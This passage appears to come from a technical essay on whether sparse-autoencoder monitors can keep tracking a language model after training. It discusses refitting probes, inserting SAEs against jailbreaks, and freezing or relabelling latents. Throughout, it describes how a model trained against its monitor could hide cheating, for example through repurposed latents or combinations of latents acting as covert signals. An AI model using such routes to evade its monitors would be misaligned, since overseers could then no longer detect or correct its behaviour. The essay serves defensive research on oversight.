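Refitting cannot recover information that the model no longer represents. The 2026 theory of Nielsen and colleagues guarantees that a new linear classifier can approximately recover a concept if the old model encoded it linearly and the new model's logits have stayed close to the old one's. Closeness in KL divergence is not enough in practice, since classifiers newly fitted to the students in the bird experiment still failed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a form of training after which newly fitted probes also lost accuracy, so the model had lost the information.

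A new classifier needs labelled examples from the changed model, and how hard these are to get depends on the behaviour. A label that describes a text, such as whether a message contains a phone number, stays valid when the model changes, so the operator can run the old examples through the new model and refit the classifier. Duan's tests allowed this because the labels belonged to the prompts. But when the label describes what the model itself does, such as whether it cheated on a task, the old examples may not include the ways the new model cheats.

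Errors in the new labels matter most when they follow a pattern. Suppose the trained model cheats in 100 of 1,000 answers and the labels identify only 40 of them. If the other 60 are a random sample of the cheats, then for every kind of activation, the chance of a "cheating" label is 40% of the chance of cheating. A good classifier still ranks the answers correctly, and lowering the threshold restores the alarms. If the 60 are all of one kind that the labelling method cannot recognise, the classifier learns to treat that kind as harmless.

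Labels from the old monitor reproduce its blind spots. A language model that reads only the answers misses cheating that leaves no trace in them. Checks of what the trained model did, such as whether it overwrote the function that tests its code, are more reliable, but developers can write them only for kinds of cheating they already know about.

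## Whether behaviour can be made to pass through the dictionary

Refitting repairs a monitor after the model has changed. Developers can also change the model so that its later layers can use only what the latents express. In an ordinary dictionary monitor, the SAE reads a copy of the activation $x$, while the later layers receive $x$ itself. If developers place the SAE in the model's path, the later layers receive only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct is discarded.

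Putting the SAE in the model's path removes one place where behaviour can persist. In the toy dictionary, the activations $(3, y)$ with $y$ below $-1$ share a code, so a monitor can't tell them apart, but the later layers of an ordinary model can. With the SAE in place, the later layers receive $(2, 0)$ for all these activations. The evenly spread signal that a sparse code mostly drops would no longer reach them either. Any behaviour that remains depends on the latents, though perhaps not the ones the monitor reads.

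### Adapting a model to its SAE

Inserting an SAE makes a model worse because the later layers no longer receive some of the information they had learned to use. When Gao and colleagues inserted one into GPT-4, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, recovered part of this loss by adjusting the model instead of the SAE. They froze the SAE and the original weights and trained small LoRA corrections, so that the model's next-token probabilities with the SAE came closer to the original model's. On Gemma 2, this closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss after only 15 million tokens. Correcting just the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement. These are the scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

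| Model | Original | With SAE | With SAE, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

Adaptation recovered between a quarter and a third of the lost accuracy, though the gain on the largest model is within the margin of error.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf extend this method in *Superposition Without Interference?*. They wanted to be able to change one latent without disturbing the effects of the others, so they penalised overlap between atoms. They began with a ready-made TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 20 active per token, and fine-tuned it on mathematics problems to minimise

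$$\frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2}{\|x\|_2} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} \langle d_i, d_j \rangle^2.$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are atoms, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried $\lambda$ values of $0$, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and trained the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder on the same problems. The two steps took 8 and 16 hours on four GPUs.

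Overlap fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test did not change significantly. Accuracy was just below the 66.5% to 77.7% reported for models with 7 billion parameters trained on the same problems. This looks better than the elastic net SAEs, where well-separated atoms came with much lower explained variance. However, the comparison is with an SAE trained without the penalty, so it shows that separating the atoms had little effect on accuracy on this task. It does not show the effect of inserting the SAE. The strictest penalty also left only about two thirds as many latents in use.

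The main test swapped one latent for another. Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 problems about men. Wherever a problem's name appeared, they switched off its latent and switched on the latent for a different name. They tested 3,960 combinations. With the strictest penalty, the model used the new name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty, and its reasoning was about as good. The old name almost never appeared. When they replaced "Mike" with a latent for aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right total.

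The result is more worrying for monitoring in a repeat on Llama 3.2 1B, where the old name sometimes survived after its latent was off, though less often with the two strictest penalties. This may be because attention in the earlier layers had already copied the name to other tokens, where other latents represented it. A monitor that reads only the name's own latent would miss those copies.

Miller and colleagues aimed to make interventions cleaner and did not test an adversary. They leave open whether better-separated atoms would make a model harder to attack. Their penalty lowers the average overlap between atoms, but the stability theorems depend on the pairs that overlap most. To save computation, they penalised only a random sample of 1,024 atoms at each training step, so any given pair of near-duplicates was sampled together in only about one step in 4,100.

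### Inserted SAEs as a defence against jailbreaks

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested adversaries who can choose prompts but cannot train the model. They inserted ready-made SAEs into six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, without retraining anything, and ran two kinds of automated jailbreak attack with full access to the model, including the SAE. With the SAEs in place, the median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for one kind of attack and from 19% to 10% for the other.

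The detailed results for the first kind show how much depends on whether the attacker prepares for the SAE:

| Model | No SAE | With SAE, attack designed for the original model | With SAE, attack designed for the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
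| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

Attackers who prepared for the SAE regained some of their success on the Gemma models and Mistral, but on the Llama models they did worse than attackers who ignored it. Since a real attacker can use whichever attack works better, the last column overstates how safe the defended Llama models are.

Sparser codes gave better protection. In Gemma 2 9B, attacks designed for the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time when 11 latents were active and 21.2% when 310 were. The SAE's placement mattered even more. In the same model, these attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% with it at layer 35. In Qwen2.5 7B, an SAE at layer 7 stopped every such attack, while one at layer 23 gave no protection.

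Saiyed and colleagues did not run a standard test of ability, so it is unclear how much the SAE harms ordinary performance. They did test harmful requests with no attack added. The SAE reduced harmful answers in five of the six models but raised them from 18.8% to 26.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that it can also damage a model's refusals. Lost ability could also explain some of the protection, because a less capable model writes fewer usable harmful answers. Chen and colleagues found that MMLU scores on the same Gemma models fell by one to six points before adaptation, and a code with only 11 active latents probably lowers them more.

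These tests counted any harmful answer as a success, whether or not a latent would have revealed it. The results are therefore evidence that putting an SAE in a model's forward pass makes the model harder to manipulate, but only indirect evidence about monitors.

### When a latent changes its meaning

Even with the unexplained part gone, a model trained against the monitor could still hide behaviour by using latents in ways their labels don't describe. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression* that people can interpret a latent as a result of the input, by looking at the text that activates it, or as a cause of the output, by changing it and watching what happens. Training can alter both while the label stays the same. If the layers before the SAE change, a latent labelled "recipes" may start to fire on passwords. If the layers after the SAE change,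 the latent may still fire only on recipes but cause the model to do something new.

Ordinary fine-tuning already changes codes a good deal. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and encoded each version's activations with SAEs made for the original model. After training on a logical inference task, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original ones, but the codes had a similarity of only 0.56. At layer 13, the similarity of the codes was 0.83. The change in the activations is larger than it sounds, since a cosine of 0.96 is a turn of 16 degrees, and a turn of 10 degrees was enough to remove one latent in the earlier example with 32 equally strong latents.

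A different code for the same text doesn't prove that any latent has changed its meaning, because the model may have come to treat the text differently. Some evidence also suggests that meanings are fairly stable. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a model on mathematics and found that switching off the latents that had changed the most destroyed its mathematical ability, while switching off random ones did not. It also cites earlier work in which latents usually kept similar meanings after fine-tuning. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, the names studied had the same latents at every penalty strength. But none of this training rewarded a model for using a latent differently from its label.

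A trainable encoder adds a further risk. Since "invoices" and "recipes" together can reproduce "passwords" in the toy dictionary, a retrained encoder could use those two instead, which would silence a monitor on "passwords" and make no difference to the later layers. Well-separated atoms prevent this. Two different codes with at most $K$ active latents can't share a reconstruction if

$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

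where $\mu$ is the mutual coherence. For $K = 20$, the coherence has to be below 0.026. That is possible in principle, since the minimum for 65,536 atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is about 0.020, but it leaves very little room.

### What combinations can carry

Good separation guarantees that every combination of latents gives the later layers a different vector, so it also lets the model use combinations as signals. The number of ways to choose 20 active latents from 65,536 allows

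$$\log_2 \binom{65{,}536}{20} \approx 259 \text{ bits}$$

per token. The strengths of the latents add more, about 140 bits at the 7 bits per value that Ayonrinde and colleagues assume. By comparison, naming one token out of a vocabulary of 256,000 takes 18 bits, and a signal to cheat takes one. A model could, for instance, treat "invoices" and "recipes" together as a cue to reveal a password, even though neither label mentions passwords.

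The 259 bits are an upper limit, because most combinations never occur and later layers may respond to many of them in the same way. An SAE does narrow the channel. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate 1,405 bits per token for one GPT-2 SAE, compared with 5,376 for the raw activation. But hiding a behaviour takes so few bits that a fourfold reduction hardly matters.

Research on concept bottleneck models suggests that this risk is real. Such a model scores an input on a set of named concepts and then chooses its answer from those scores alone. The scores often carry information that the concepts don't contain, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict "male". Leakage like this is hard to notice because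 it doesn't lower accuracy.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels across the training images, so that the labels contained no information about the picture. One type of bottleneck stayed almost as accurate as with the true labels, because its last step uses continuous scores. A type with yes-or-no concepts stayed at or near chance. Rounding every latent to on or off might therefore reduce leakage in an SAE too, though it would make the reconstruction worse. Rounding would remove the information in how strongly each latent fires, but not the 259 bits in which latents are active.

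### Freezing the earlier layers

The most direct reply is to freeze the SAE and every layer before it. Each latent then responds to a given text exactly as it did when people labelled it, and the model can influence its codes only through the words it writes. This gives the same protection as reading activations from a frozen copy, but doesn't require a second model. The layers after the SAE can still be adapted. For the JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues changed only those layers, because changes to earlier ones could have altered how many latents were active.

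The drawback is that a large part of the model can no longer learn. With an SAE after layer 13, half of Gemma 2 2B would be frozen. This may matter especially for safety training, because Chopra found that it affected earlier layers more than the other tasks did. None of these studies measured how much less effective reinforcement learning is under this restriction.

Freezing also doesn't stop the later layers from learning to respond to old latents in new ways. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the part of the model that scores concepts finished training before the part that uses the scores began. The frozen scores contained information beyond what their labels described, and the second part learned to use it.

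The code holds everything the later layers receive, but not what they compute from it. Those layers can also pass their results on to later tokens. Attention at layer 20, for example, reads what layer 19 computed for earlier tokens, and none of that goes back through an SAE at layer 13. A decision to cheat could therefore form after the SAE and influence many later tokens before any sign of it appeared in the text.

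More SAEs would shorten these unmonitored stretches. Chen and colleagues tried this in Llama 3.1 8B. With three SAEs in the path, adaptation raised the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token from 2.9% to 8.6%. With seven, it raised it from 0.04% to 6.2%. Adaptation made a large difference, but the model still predicted less accurately with seven SAEs than with three.

Models that are sparse from the start may avoid some of this loss in performance. *TopK Language Models* (2025) reports that models with sparse activations in all but the last two layers perform comparably to ordinary ones. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, use a fixed dictionary whose coherence can't exceed $2/\sqrt{d} + 1/d$ for activations with $d$ entries, or about 0.045 in their model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training that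 model took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary one of similar ability. They placed the bottleneck before each MLP, the part of a layer that processes tokens separately, so attention can still pass information around it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deliberately keeps an unexplained part in the model and switches it off at random during training, which discourages the model from relying on that part but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

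### Labelling the latents again

Developers who want to train the whole model can relabel its latents at intervals. This is feasible for single latents. Miller and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from up to 20 snippets of about 21 tokens. Relabelling all 65,536 latents this way would take about 28 million tokens of snippets per round. But the labels were rough. Given a description and five snippets, another run of the same language model picked the right snippet only 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

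Describing every combination of latents in the same way is not feasible. The roughly 2.1 billion pairs alone would take some 900 billion tokens, and a signal could involve three or more latents. New descriptions would also cover only the text that activates a latent. To find out whether the latent's effect had changed, someone would have to switch it on and off in the retrained model and compare the answers.

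A compromise is to train the whole model but limit how much the latents' values can change. *From Weights to Features* (2026) does this with a frozen SAE to stop a model from losing old skills as it learns new ones. It compares each latent's value with its value in the original model on the same sample of text and discourages large differences. The latents' labels should stay accurate for similar text, and the model can learn more freely than if part of it were frozen. The limit does not cover rare text outside the sample, or changes in how later layers use a latent.

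Developers could also borrow a test used on concept bottleneck models that measures how well supposedly irrelevant concepts predict the answer. For an SAE, they would train a classifier to detect cheating using only latents whose labels are unrelated to it, once on the original model and once on the trained one. Higher accuracy on the trained model would suggest that information about cheating had moved into those latents, even if no single label looked wrong. Like refitting, this test needs reliable examples of cheating from the trained model.
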